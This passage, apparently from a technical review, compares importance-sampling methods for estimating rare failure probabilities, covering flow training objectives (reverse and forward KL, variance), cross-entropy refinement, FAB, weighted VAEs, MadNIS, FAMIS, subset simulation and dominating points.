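| Share of draws in the lower disk | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-square |
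|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 249 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 6.21 | 250,000 |

As the proposal's probability on the lower disk shrinks, the reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.69. A proposal that puts one draw in a thousand in the lower disk has almost the same loss as one that puts none there, so gradient descent on this loss does little to bring back a region that the flow has nearly stopped sampling. The forward KL keeps growing as that probability shrinks, and the chi-square divergence grows in inverse proportion to it.

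*Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Jerfel, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues for forward KL on these grounds, citing a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of draws importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the forward KL. This is only a rough guide when a whole region gets too few draws. In the last row, exp(6.21) is about 500, yet it takes a million draws to expect a single one in the lower disk. The chi-square column shows the true number of draws needed, which is an argument for minimizing the variance itself.

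### Two gradients that differ by a power

Müller, McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Importance Sampling*, worked out how to train a flow on either objective. Their application was image rendering, where a program estimates the brightness of each pixel by averaging over random light paths. Let f be a non-negative integrand, F its unknown integral and w(x) = f(x)/q(x) the weight of a draw. The ideal density is f/F. Only one term of the forward KL depends on the flow:

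KL(f/F ‖ q) = constant − (1/F) ∫ f(x) log q(x) dx.

Differentiating with respect to the flow's parameters, and writing f as w times q, gives

∇KL = −(1/F) × average over x from q of [w(x) ∇log q(x)].

The variance of one weighted draw is ∫ f(x)²/q(x) dx − F². Since ∇q = q ∇log q, its gradient is

∇Var = −∫ (f(x)²/q(x)) ∇log q(x) dx = −average over x from q of [w(x)² ∇log q(x)].

Both gradients raise the flow's density at the draws where the integrand is large. They differ only in whether they scale each draw's contribution by its weight or by the square of its weight. The unknown factor 1/F doesn't matter, because common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient.

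The two objectives belong to a wider family, the α-divergences. Midgley, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap*, write it as

D_α(q*‖q) = −(1/(α(1 − α))) ∫ q*(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx.

The same steps as above give a gradient of

−(1/α) × average over x from q of [(q*(x)/q(x))^α ∇log q(x)].

Setting α = 1 gives forward KL and α = 2 gives the variance. As α approaches 0, the power becomes a logarithm and the formula becomes the derivative-free gradient of reverse KL. A draw whose density is a thousand times too low gets a weight of about 7 under reverse KL, 1,000 under forward KL and a million under the variance. This difference explains why the weighted objectives protect against omission and why they are harder to train on.

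### The cross-entropy method with a flow

For a failure probability P, the integrand is f(x) = 1[g(x) ≤ 0] p(x), and its integral F equals P. A draw from q that fails has weight p(x)/q(x), and any other draw has weight zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient doesn't involve the simulator's derivatives, and the hard failure indicator causes no problems, so in principle the target needs no tempering.

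If the draws stay fixed while the flow changes, the KL gradient is that of the weighted log-likelihood, Σ wᵢ log q(xᵢ). The classical cross-entropy method maximizes exactly this sum in each round. A Gaussian has a formula for the maximum and a flow needs gradient steps, but everything else carries over, including the series of easier events:

1. Start the flow q as a copy of the nominal distribution, with every layer set to the identity.
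2. Draw N inputs from q and run the simulator on each. Store the inputs, their scores and their densities under q.
3. Set the threshold a and the weights wᵢ as in the classical method, using the stored densities. Draws that score above a get the weight zero.
4. Take gradient steps that increase Σ wᵢ log q(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ. Only the flow's parameters change; the draws and weights stay as they are.
5. If a is above zero, return to step 2 with the new flow. Otherwise, draw a fresh sample for the final estimate.

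Each round takes one batch of simulator calls, however many gradient steps follow. NOFIS, by contrast, ran the simulator on a new batch in each of the 20 epochs of a stage. Deutschmann and Götz (2024), in *Accelerating HEP simulations with Neural Importance Sampling*, get the same saving for the variance objective. They point out that ∫ f²/q is an integral like any other, so one can estimate it with draws from a separate density r:

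∫ f(x)²/q(x) dx = average over x from r of [f(x)² / (q(x) r(x))].

In step 4, this means decreasing Σ wᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), where wᵢ contains the old density and q is the current flow. As the flow's density at a draw rises, that draw has less influence on the parameters, whereas under the cross-entropy objective its weight stays constant throughout the round.

Reusing draws can cause a flow to overfit, a risk that hardly exists for a single Gaussian. A flow is flexible enough to put a narrow spike on every failure in the batch, which increases the weighted log-likelihood without limit but makes a terrible proposal. Two safeguards are to hold out some of the weighted failures and stop training when the flow's fit to them no longer improves, and to use fresh draws in every round.

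### When a few draws carry the gradient

Suppose that the flow has already learned the shape of both disks but sends 95% of its draws to the upper one. A draw there has weight P × 0.5/0.95, and a draw in the lower disk has weight P × 0.5/0.05, which is 19 times as large. A typical batch of 20 looks like this:

| | Draws | Weight of each | Share of Σw | Share of Σw² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper disk | 19 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% | 5% |
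| Lower disk | 1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 95% |

When a batch of 20 contains one draw from the lower disk, that draw carries as much weight as the other 19 together in the KL gradient, and 19 times their combined weight in the variance gradient. Both gradients then correctly move probability to the lower disk. But about 36% of batches of this size contain no draw from the lower disk. All 20 weights are then equal, and either gradient moves slightly more probability to the upper disk. The objective is right on average, but most batches either miss the lower disk or are dominated by one draw.

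The imbalance gets worse as the lower disk's share of the draws shrinks. If one draw in a thousand goes to the lower disk, two out of three batches of 400 contain no draws from it. When exactly one draw in a batch lands there, it accounts for 71% of the total weight and more than 99.9% of the total squared weight.

At a cold start, only about one in 500 batches of 400 nominal draws contains a failure of the two-disk event. In every other batch all the weights are zero, so the gradient is zero and the flow does not change. The tempered reverse-KL loss would already have a nonzero gradient here. The weighted objective gets one only from the easier events in step 3, and a poor choice of those events can lead the flow away from a failure region. The weights correct for regions that the last proposal sampled too rarely, but they have no effect on a region it did not sample.

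The difficulty grows with dimension. If the inputs are independent under both q* and q, the weight is a product of one ratio per input, and the second moments multiply. If each input has a chi-square divergence of only 0.05, 100 inputs together have a divergence of about 130. *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2020) examines the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the size of its average relative to its random variation. It concludes that unbiased gradient methods will often need "catastrophically large amounts of computation" in high dimensions for any α other than zero. Even on simple problems, the methods broke down at around 100 dimensions, or at values of α around 0.4, well below the value that corresponds to forward KL.

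The rendering results fit this account. Müller and colleagues had to cap the length of the variance gradient at 50 to train on it. The variance objective still gave worse images than forward KL by every error measure on every test scene, even though it matches the estimation error. It did produce fewer and less extreme outliers. That could matter more for a failure probability than for an image, because a study's whole result may be a single estimate of P, while an image can tolerate one bad pixel among 230,000.

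Capping a gradient makes the variance objective easier to train, but it removes some of the objective's protection against missed regions. The very large weights that make training unstable also indicate that the flow puts too little probability on a region, and the cap limits how far one such draw can move the flow.

### Starting from a rough proposal

One remedy is to use the weighted objective only after another method has produced a proposal with usable weights. Jerfel and colleagues start with a single Gaussian fitted by reverse KL, which reliably finds a peak of the target, and then add Gaussians one at a time. For each new one, they draw from the existing mixture, scale the weights to sum to one, and choose the new component and its share of the mixture to minimize the weighted estimate of the forward KL. If the existing mixture puts too little probability on an area, draws from that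 area have large weights and move the new component toward it. Because the draws come from the existing mixture, they don't move as the new component changes, which reduces noise in the gradient.

Jerfel and colleagues tested the method on Bayesian regression, where the target is the distribution of a model's parameters given data. They scored each method by the average log-probability it gave to held-out observations (higher is better). For a small neural network with 503 parameters, trained on measurements of concrete, a Gaussian fitted by reverse KL scored −3.230. One fitted by forward KL from the start scored worse, at −3.328, while starting with reverse KL and adding one forward-KL component scored best, at −3.193. The argument for refinement predicts this ordering. But on housing data, with 753 parameters, forward KL from the start was best at −2.677, and adding components made the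 score worse, which Jerfel and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

Jerfel and colleagues also prove that the mixture's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of components if the densities are bounded above and below. The proof concerns the optimization and doesn't reduce the noise in the weights. They name the variance of their forward-KL estimate as the main remaining challenge.

For rare events, the first stage is the hard part. The regression targets are smooth and positive everywhere, so an optimizer can climb to a peak from any starting point. Jerfel and colleagues also place each new component by following the gradient of the gap between the target and the mixture. A failure indicator is flat on both sides of the boundary, so placing components this way would require a tempered target and derivatives of g.

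Lorek and colleagues fill the gap with a search that produces a mixture of Gaussians, which they refine with a flow. The mixture supplies the samples the flow trains on, by forward or reverse KL, and replaces the standard normal as the flow's base distribution. The flow therefore starts with one clump per component and only has to reshape them.

### Moving the draws to where the flow is wrong

Midgley and colleagues keep the variance objective and change where the training draws come from. Their method is called flow annealed importance sampling bootstrap (FAB). It rests on another way of writing the gradient. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of ∫ q*²/q is

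−average over x from m of [∇log q(x)], where m is proportional to q*(x)²/q(x).

Draws from m all have equal weight, so no single draw dominates. The density m is high where the target is high and the flow is low. For the flow that sends 95% of its draws to the upper disk, m has 95% of its mass in the lower disk. A batch of 20 draws from m would contain about 19 from the lower disk, compared with about one in a batch from the flow.

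Nobody can sample from m directly, so FAB uses annealed importance sampling to move the flow's own draws towards it. Each draw takes a few Markov chain steps through a series of densities that lead from q to m, and receives a weight that corrects for the remaining difference between its distribution and m. The flow then trains on the moved draws by weighted maximum likelihood. FAB stores these draws in a buffer and reuses those with large weights more often. When the flow's density at a stored draw rises, FAB reduces that draw's weight, which shifts training towards areas that the flow still covers poorly.

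In one test, the target was a mixture of 40 Gaussians in the plane, and the flow initially covered only a small corner of it. FAB with the buffer found all 40 components and reached an effective sample size of 62% of the number of draws. A flow that minimized the same α = 2 divergence on its own draws reached 0.7%. Both flows had the same architecture and the same training budget in flow evaluations, so the difference came from the draws used for training.

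The main application was alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms. FAB reached an effective sample size of 92.8%, compared with 2.8% for a flow fitted by maximum likelihood to samples from a molecular dynamics simulation. It also used about a hundred times fewer evaluations of the molecule's energy. Midgley and colleagues also show that the noise in their gradient needn't grow with dimension if the number of intermediate densities grows in proportion to the dimension. The analysis assumes independent coordinates and perfect Markov chain moves.

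A failure event would take away some of these advantages. The intermediate densities are products of powers of q and m. Because m is zero wherever the system does not fail, every intermediate density except q itself would also be zero there, and none of them could guide a draw toward the failure set from outside it. FAB would need a tempered target or a series of thresholds, as reverse-KL training does. Each Markov chain step would also need a simulator call. Midgley and colleagues used eight intermediate densities for the molecule, but its energy can be computed quickly from a formula.

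### A variational autoencoder on weighted failures

*Variational autoencoder with weighted samples for high-dimensional non-parametric adaptive importance sampling* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and colleagues, 2023) keeps the cross-entropy method's weighted draws but uses a variational autoencoder as the density model. The autoencoder describes each input x through a short hidden vector z. The decoder network maps z to the mean and variances of a Gaussian for x, and the encoder network maps x to a Gaussian over the values of z that could have produced it. The model's density is the average of the decoder's Gaussians over all z, which is in effect an infinite mixture.

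That average has no closed form, so log q(x) is not available for training. It does have a computable lower bound:

log q(x) ≥ average over z from e(z|x) of [log d(x|z)] − KL(e(z|x) ‖ b(z)),

where e is the encoder, d the decoder and b the distribution of z from which new samples start. Demange-Chryst and colleagues multiply the bound for each draw by its importance weight and maximize the sum. They learn b as well, as a mixture of 75 components, because a single Gaussian suits a target with several peaks badly. They start those components at failures picked with probability proportional to weight.

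The final estimate needs exact densities, which the model does not provide. The method therefore draws 1,000 values of z once and keeps them fixed. The decoder maps each value to a Gaussian, and the proposal is the equally weighted mixture of these Gaussians. Its density is a finite sum, so the importance weights are exact and the estimate is unbiased.

In a ten-dimensional test, the target had two equal Gaussian peaks, one at 2.5 in every coordinate and the other at −2.5, and the first proposal was a standard normal between them. Over 100 runs, the autoencoder found both peaks 72% of the time, compared with 7% for a Gaussian mixture, even though the mixture had the correct number of components. Demange-Chryst and colleagues cannot say why the gap is so large, but they suggest the lower-dimensional hidden vector or training in small batches as possible reasons.

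Both methods fitted their proposals by weighted maximum likelihood, which is supposed to penalize a proposal for leaving out part of the target distribution. The autoencoder still lost a peak in 28 runs, though it fitted the other peak well each time. Demange-Chryst and colleagues attribute this to the same problem as in the batch above, where a few weights are much larger than the rest and the next proposal concentrates around those samples.

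They then ran the cross-entropy method with the autoencoder on two failure problems. The first had 100 inputs, four failure regions and P = 9.3 × 10⁻⁴. With 40,000 simulator calls, the coefficient of variation over 100 runs was 5.3%. They compared this with a mixture that models an input's direction and its distance from the origin separately, which suits problems with many Gaussian inputs. With 50,000 calls, the mixture's coefficient of variation was 31% with four components and 7.6% with five, and it never converged with three. The second problem was a vibrating system with 200 inputs, two failure regions and P = 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. The autoencoder did worse than the mixture here, with a coefficient of variation of 8.7% using 30,000 calls, compared with 3.7% for two components and 2.5% for three, each using 40,000 calls.

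The autoencoder's advantage is that users don't have to specify the number of failure regions. It was about ten times more efficient than plain Monte Carlo in both problems. Neither problem tested the cold start severely, because a first batch of 10,000 nominal draws contains four to nine failures on average.

### Particle physics

The most mature use of a variance-trained flow is in simulating collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists integrate over the momenta of all outgoing particles and draw simulated events from the same distribution. The standard tool, VEGAS, adapts a separate grid for each variable, so it cannot represent correlations between them. MadNIS replaces the grids with flows. *MadNIS, Ready for Production at LO* (Heimel, Mattelaer and colleagues, 2026) reports that MadNIS will become the default for leading-order calculations in the event generator MadGraph.

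MadNIS minimizes the variance of the integral directly, alternating between new draws and stored ones. To make the reuse reliable, Heimel and colleagues store nothing from the first 1,000 iterations, limit the influence of very large weights, and replace stored draws often, because too much reuse led to overfitting.

Across 14 types of collision, with default settings, the trained flows generated events between 1.27 and 247 times as fast as VEGAS on the same hardware, excluding training time. The gains were largest for collisions with many outgoing particles, where the variables are most strongly correlated. For top-quark pairs with one, two or three additional jets (sprays of particles), MadNIS recovers its training time after generating 9 million, 150,000 and 6,000 events, respectively. *Sampling NNLO QCD phase space with normalizing flows* (Janßen, Poncelet and Schumann, 2026) applies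 flows to calculations two perturbative orders higher, whose integrands take much longer to evaluate. It reports that flows cut the computation needed for a given precision by up to a factor of eight when evaluating the integrand takes most of the time.

These are strong results for the objective, but training starts from much better conditions than it would in a failure study. Physicists know from theory where the integrand peaks, for example near the mass of an unstable particle. MadNIS splits the integral into channels based on the Feynman diagrams of the process, and each channel has an analytic change of variables that already concentrates draws near its peaks. A short VEGAS run then adapts the grids, and the flow starts from the adapted grids. Even for top-quark pairs with three jets, VEGAS alone yields about 1.6 usable events per 1,000 draws, so the first training batches contain plenty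 of signal. The smallest speed-up, a factor of 1.27, came from a process that the analytic changes of variables already describe well.

Deutschmann and Götz try to avoid needing such knowledge. They begin training with uniform draws over the whole integration range, so that every relevant region gets some coverage however the flow starts out. They switch to drawing from a frozen copy of the flow once its samples estimate the loss equally accurately. On three two-dimensional test functions, the trained flows reduced the variance by factors of 89 to 1,800 compared with uniform sampling.

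Uniform draws would also find the two disks, since about 4% of draws from a square 12 units wide land in one of them. In ten dimensions, with two balls of radius 1 in a cube of the same width, the share falls to about 8 in 10¹¹. A flow trained on weighted failures can correct a proposal that visits every failure region, but too rarely or in the wrong proportions. When there are many inputs and no theory of where the failures lie, that first proposal has to come from another source.

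## The case for finding all failure regions before fitting

In practice, every training objective described so far is a sum over inputs that the simulator has scored. A failure region that contains none of those inputs adds nothing to the sum, so training would produce the same proposal if the region did not exist, whichever divergence it minimized. Forward KL heavily penalizes a proposal for omitting a failure region, but only in its exact form, which averages over all failures, including those that were never sampled.

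Exploration and fitting also need different draws. Exploration needs only a few in each failure region, since a weighted fit can correct their proportions later, while fitting needs many that already resemble samples from the ideal proposal.

Lorek and colleagues therefore search for failure regions before fitting the proposal. Helal and Elvira do both at once, but reserve part of every training batch for exploration.

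### Coverage-first initialization

The search of Lorek and colleagues, called coverage-first initialization, is a cross-entropy method without the importance weights. The proposal is a mixture of Gaussians, with 16 components in the main experiments:

1. Draw 25,000 inputs from the current mixture and run the simulator on each.
2. Set the threshold a so that 20% of the batch scores at or below it.
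3. Fit a new mixture to those 5,000 draws by maximum likelihood, counting each draw equally.
4. Blend the parameters, with a weight of 0.75 on the new values and 0.25 on the old ones.
5. Return to the first step unless a has reached zero, for at most 100 rounds.

If every fit were perfect, the proposal would equal the nominal distribution restricted to the last event, so every draw inside that event would have the same weight and weighting would make no difference. Real mixtures only approximate this restricted distribution. Weights correct for the error but make the fit noisier.

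The noise grows quickly with the number of inputs. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the chi-square divergence is about 130, so 5,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about 38 equally weighted ones. That is too few to estimate even one 100 × 100 covariance matrix, whereas an unweighted fit uses all 5,000 draws.

Weights also pull the proposal towards inputs that are likely under the nominal distribution. Suppose the current draws are split evenly between two groups of near-failures, one 3 units from the origin and the other 4. The nominal density is 33 times higher at the nearer group, so a weighted fit gives that group about 97% of the new mixture. An unweighted fit keeps the even split, which is useful when the farther group leads to most of the failures.

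The drawback is that unweighted fits shrink. Suppose there is a single standard normal input, failure occurs above 4, and the proposal is one Gaussian. The top 20% of a Gaussian's draws have less than half its standard deviation, so each fit is narrower than the last and each step is shorter. With the blending above, the steps add up to only 2.9, and the search stalls before it reaches a failure. A weighted fit would not stall, because in each round it targets the nominal distribution beyond the threshold, and the spread of that distribution shrinks far more slowly.

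Lorek and colleagues prevent the collapse by setting a lower bound on each component's covariance. They relax the bound when the thresholds stop moving and restore it at the end. With the bound in place throughout, the one-dimensional search passes 4 in its sixth round. Their search returned an estimate of zero for the two-sided version of this event when they ran it without the bound. Six rounds take 150,000 simulator calls, nearly five times as many as NOFIS used in training for the two-disk event.

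### Refining the mixture

Once the thresholds reach zero, the mixture produces many failures, but not necessarily in the right proportions. Lorek and colleagues then fit the mixture to the actual target by minimizing forward or reverse KL, using samples from the mixture found by the search. Forward KL reintroduces the cross-entropy method's importance weights, which correct the proportions.

The weights can still cause problems during fitting, even after the failure regions have been found. On a linear event with 100 inputs, forward-KL refinement raised the coefficient of variation from 5.8% to 19%, while reverse-KL refinement lowered it to 0.6%. Finding the regions first therefore doesn't settle which divergence to use for fitting.

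The optional flow stage then reshapes the refined mixture in 1,000 gradient steps at a very low learning rate. This stage does not search for failure regions. If the mixture has missed one, its draws will almost never land there, so the flow is unlikely to learn to cover it.

### Three peaks

An obvious alternative to this search is to start from many random points and climb towards failure by following the gradient. Jerfel and colleagues place their mixture components in a similar way. Lorek and colleagues built an example in which it goes wrong. A high value of h means failure here, so g(x) is some level minus h(x), and h is the largest of three functions:

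h₁(x) = exp(−((x₁ − 4)² + x₂²)/8),
h₂(x) = exp(−(x₁² + (x₂ − 4)²)/8),
h₃(x) = 2.8 exp(−((x₁ − 3.3)² + (x₂ − 3.3)²)/1.6) − 0.9 exp(−x₁²/0.7) − 0.9 exp(−x₂²/0.7).

The first two peaks, at (4, 0) and (0, 4), are broad and have height 1. The third, at (3.3, 3.3), is narrow and almost three times as high. Most starting points lie near the origin, where the slope leads to one of the broad peaks. The first row below shows how many of 1,000 climbs ended at each peak, and the other rows show how many mixture components settled there.

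| Method | Peak at (4, 0) | Peak at (0, 4) | Peak at (3.3, 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 1,000 restarts | 499 | 501 | 0 |
| Coverage-first, 6 components | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Coverage-first, 16 components | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Coverage-first, 18 components | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Every climb missed the third peak, which is the highest, partly because there were too few starting points. Numerical integration shows that about 8 in 10,000 nominal draws land on that peak's slope, where h₃ is the largest of the three functions. A thousand restarts would include 0.8 such points on average, and none nearly half the time. The first batch of 25,000 draws in the coverage-first search would include about 20. Those draws score high enough to survive the first threshold, so the mixture can move up the slope from there.

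In a second example, the function grows without limit in some directions, so gradient ascent diverges, while the threshold search can stop once it reaches the failure level. Both examples are good evidence against restarts from the nominal distribution, but weaker evidence about hidden regions, because a moderately large batch can find the slope of the third peak.

### FAMIS

Helal and Elvira call their method FAMIS, for flow-based adaptive multiple importance sampling. It starts from N Gaussians, each with its own mean, covariance and share αₙ of the mixture, and passes all of them through one flow with six affine coupling layers. Each Gaussian becomes a component qₙ(x), and the proposal is

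q(x) = Σₙ αₙ qₙ(x).

Because the Gaussian components can sit far apart, the flow doesn't have to stretch a single Gaussian over several failure regions. Instead, it learns the curvature that the regions share. The same batch of simulations trains every component, so adding more requires no extra simulator calls.

The training draws come from a broader density,

r(x) = (1 − ε) q(x) + ε c(x),

where c is a product of Cauchy distributions, one per input. Cauchy distributions have very heavy tails. With unit scale, one draw in about 700 lands in a given disk of the two-disk event, compared with one in about 420,000 from the nominal distribution. The exploration share ε starts between 30% and 50% and falls to between 5% and 15%.

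FAMIS softens its target in two ways. In place of the failure indicator it uses the same kind of sigmoid as Lorek and colleagues,

s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(k(g(x) − a))),

whose threshold a falls from 5 to zero while its sharpness k rises to between 10 and 25. It then raises the product p(x)s(x) to the power 1/t, where the temperature t falls from 20 to 1 over most of the run. NOFIS softens only the failure condition, whereas the temperature also flattens the nominal density. A standard normal density raised to the power 1/20 is a normal density with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which puts roughly 1% of its mass in each disk. Early in training, the target therefore reaches far-off failures even where no near-failures lead to them.

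Each of the 700 iterations draws 100 inputs from r and runs the simulator on them. FAMIS gives each draw the weight target(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ), scales the weights wᵢ to sum to one, and updates the mixture shares:

new αₙ = Σᵢ wᵢ αₙ qₙ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The fraction αₙqₙ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the probability that component n produced a draw at xᵢ. A component that accounts for 70% of the total weight gets a share of 70%. A component whose share falls to zero stays at zero, because the formula multiplies by the old share, αₙ.

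A gradient step then changes the Gaussians and the flow to reduce

(1 − β) × reverse KL + β × forward KL − λ × repulsion,

with β falling from 0.5 to 0.1 and λ fixed at 2. FAMIS estimates both divergences from the same 100 draws. A draw counts in proportion to q(x)/r(x) in the reverse-KL term and in proportion to its weight wᵢ in the forward-KL term.

This difference matters when the mixture has missed a region. Suppose ε is 0.3 and the mixture matches the ideal proposal in the upper disk but puts almost no probability in the lower one. About one batch in 23 then contains a Cauchy draw from the lower disk. That draw has almost no weight in the reverse-KL term, because q is close to zero there. With the final target, it would carry about 96% of the total weight in the forward-KL term on average. The forward-KL term therefore moves the mixture toward the lower disk once a Cauchy draw lands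 there. Without the Cauchy draws, neither term would reflect the missed region.

### What repulsion can separate

Repulsion is meant to stop several components from settling in the same place. An earlier version appears in *Gradient-based Adaptive Importance Samplers* (Elvira, Chouzenoux and colleagues, 2022), which adapts a set of Gaussian proposals. Gradient steps pull each mean towards a peak of the target, while a force between every pair of means pushes them apart. With two inputs, the force is inversely proportional to the distance between the means, so it weakens as they separate but never reaches zero.

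FAMIS measures overlap instead of distance. It compares each component with the whole mixture by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(qₙ, q) = ½ KL(qₙ‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (qₙ + q)/2.

This divergence is zero when the two densities agree and never exceeds log 2. The repulsion term sums it over all components. For two equal components that do not overlap, the sum is 0.43 whether they are 5 units apart or 50. Repulsion therefore pushes components apart only until they stop overlapping, and it does not depend on where failures lie.

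The divergence term has no effect on the flow. All components go through the same transformation T, so at x = T(z) every density in the formula equals its base density at z divided by the same determinant, |det J(z)|. The determinant cancels because the divergence depends only on ratios of densities. Averaging over x drawn from a component is also equivalent to averaging over z drawn from its Gaussian. The divergence between the transformed components is therefore the same as between the original Gaussians, as Helal and Elvira point out, and its gradient with respect to the flow's parameters is zero. When the divergence is estimated from a finite batch, this holds only on average.

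Repulsion thus keeps the Gaussians apart before the flow acts on them, but the flow can bring them back together. If it mapped one Gaussian to the left half of the upper disk and another to the right half, the repulsion term would be the same as if it had mapped each to a different disk. Only the fitting terms can distinguish these cases, and they require draws from the lower disk.

### The final sample and the number of components

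FAMIS drops the exploration component before it estimates the probability. The last 2,000 draws come from the learned mixture alone, so the estimate omits any failure region the mixture missed. Drawing 10% of them from the Cauchy component would help only a little, since those 200 draws would hit a missed disk in about one run in four.

The training draws would make a better check. If ε falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.1, a run of 700 batches includes about 17,500 Cauchy draws, of which about 25 land in each disk. The simulator has already scored these draws. An estimate from them alone would be rough, but 25 failures where the mixture has almost no density would show that the mixture was missing a failure region. FAMIS uses these draws for training but leaves them out of the final estimate.

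The user also has to choose N, the number of components. Helal and Elvira's results depend on how N compares with the number of failure regions, although they present FAMIS as needing no prior knowledge of that number. One of their test events, |x₁x₂| ≥ 10, has four equal failure regions, one in each quadrant. With two components, increasing the batch size from 50 to 1,000 only reduced the typical relative error from 51% to 38%. With four components, the error was 3.3% and 1.4% for the same batch sizes. Missing two of the four regions would give an error of 50%, so many of the two-component runs probably missed two.

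Two components were enough for an event whose four bulges join in a ring, which suggests that gaps between regions cause the difficulty. A cautious user could choose a large number of components, N, without extra simulator calls, but Helal and Elvira advise against this when batches are small, because each component then has too few draws to learn from.

### Failure regions that thresholds lose

Cross-entropy methods, coverage-first initialization and subset simulation all lower one threshold over the whole input space. This works when the inputs with the lowest scores so far are the ones closest to failure. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed examples where they are not. In one, two standard normal inputs determine the score g = min(g₁, g₂), with

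g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1x₁ up to x₁ = 3.5, and 4 − x₁ beyond it,
g₂ = 2.3 − x₂ up to x₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ beyond it.

The system fails when x₁ reaches 4 or x₂ reaches 5. The first is about 110 times as likely. But near the origin the score falls ten times as fast in the x₂ direction, and the steep and gentle stretches swap places farther out. The normal distribution gives the probability of meeting each threshold by either route:

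| Threshold | Through x₁ | Through x₂ | Share through x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.055 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.00023 | 0.036 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.00011 | 0.023 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% |
| 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% |

The part of the intermediate event that leads to almost all failures shrinks to half a percent of that event at a threshold of 0.3, before its share grows again. A sample of 500 draws would have only two or three in that part, and losing them would mean missing the main failure region.

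In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) ran subset simulation on this event 10,000 times with 500 draws per level. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, very close to the reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, but most runs gave estimates that were far too low, and the typical error was 1.9 orders of magnitude. The average was accurate only because a minority of runs greatly overestimated the probability. An engineer who runs the method once would probably get an estimate that is far too low.

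Their remedy is to divide the space into cones around the origin and lower a separate threshold in each. When each failure region had its own cone, the typical error fell to 0.5 orders of magnitude with about 6% more simulator calls, but it stayed at 1.9 when the main region shared a cone with half of the smaller one. Someone therefore has to choose the cones well. The default of one cone per combination of input signs would require more than a million cones for 20 inputs. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) also traces failures of subset simulation to the shape of the input domain or of the score function, and proposes a branching version.

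Coverage-first initialization is partly protected here because its batches are 50 times as large as those in this experiment and it does not use weights, so low nominal density on the x₁ route does not reduce a component's share. It still applies one threshold everywhere, so a component whose draws all miss the threshold has no samples to fit. FAMIS is better suited to this event because its Cauchy draws do not depend on the score, and about 8% of them have x₁ above 4 if the scale is one.

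Thresholds don't help find a failure region that has no milder near-failures around it. A software fault triggered only by a narrow combination of inputs could produce such a region. Suppose the two-disk event had a third disk at (3.8, −3.8), and the scores outside it gave no warning of failure. The falling thresholds would still lead to the first two disks. A first batch of 25,000 nominal draws would have about a 6% chance of hitting the third, and later batches would concentrate elsewhere. Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that their search and a finite mixture may miss failure regions and may approximate narrow or irregular ones poorly.

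With two inputs, random exploration can find such a pocket, judging by the 25 Cauchy draws per disk. With ten inputs, only about one unit-scale Cauchy draw in two million would land in a ball of radius 1 centred 5.4 units from the origin along one axis, so the 17,500 exploration draws of a FAMIS run would have less than a 1% chance of reaching it.

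## The case for learning a conservative failure set first

A flow can only learn from simulated inputs. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, therefore rely on an assumption about the shape of the failure set, which can provide information about untested inputs. They use it to build a larger set that contains every failure, then estimate that set's probability to get an upper bound on P. Overestimating P may lead to unnecessary testing, but this is safer than underestimating it, which can put a dangerous system into use.

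In a warning example from Arief and colleagues, the input x is standard normal, and the system fails when x is above γ or below −kγ, with k less than 3. The proposal is a unit-variance Gaussian centred at γ. They prove that its relative variance grows exponentially with γ, yet a sample of moderate size gives an estimate close to the probability of the upper tail alone, with a small measured error. With γ = 4 and k = 1, the estimate from 1,000 draws would be about half the true probability, with an estimated coefficient of variation of about 7%. The true relative variance per draw is about 10¹⁵, almost all of it from lower-tail draws that no realistic run would contain.

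### Dominating points

Arief and colleagues want a proposal that accounts for every dominating point, a concept from large-deviations theory. For standard normal inputs, a set of failing points a₁, a₂, … is a dominating set if every failing input x satisfies

aⱼ · (x − aⱼ) ≥ 0

for at least one j, and if removing any point would break this property. In two dimensions, draw a line through aⱼ at right angles to the line from the origin to aⱼ. The condition puts x on the far side of it. Of all the inputs on that side, aⱼ is the closest to the origin and so the most likely.

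The two-disk event has two dominating points, (3.09, 3.09) and (−3.09, −3.09), where the disks come closest to the origin. A single connected failure region can also have more than one dominating point. In Breitung's event, the system fails when x₁ reaches 4 or x₂ reaches 5. The dominating points are (4, 0) and (0, 5).

These points matter because they limit the importance weights. For a unit-variance Gaussian centred at a, the weight is

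p(x)/q(x) = exp(−|a|²/2 − a · (x − a)),

which is at most exp(−|a|²/2) on the far side of the line. A mixture with one Gaussian per dominating point therefore keeps the weight of every failure small. With equal shares on the two disks, no failing draw weighs more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 29 times P, so the relative variance per draw cannot exceed about 28.

### Building a set that contains every failure

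The method, Deep-PrAE, assumes that the failure set is monotone. For failures in the positive quadrant, this means that if an input fails, every input at least as large in all coordinates fails too. Other quadrants work the same way with signs reversed. A random walk that fails by crossing a level is an example, since larger steps can only push the path higher. The method has five steps:

1. Draw inputs with any rare-event method, such as cross-entropy, and run the simulator to label each one as failing or safe.
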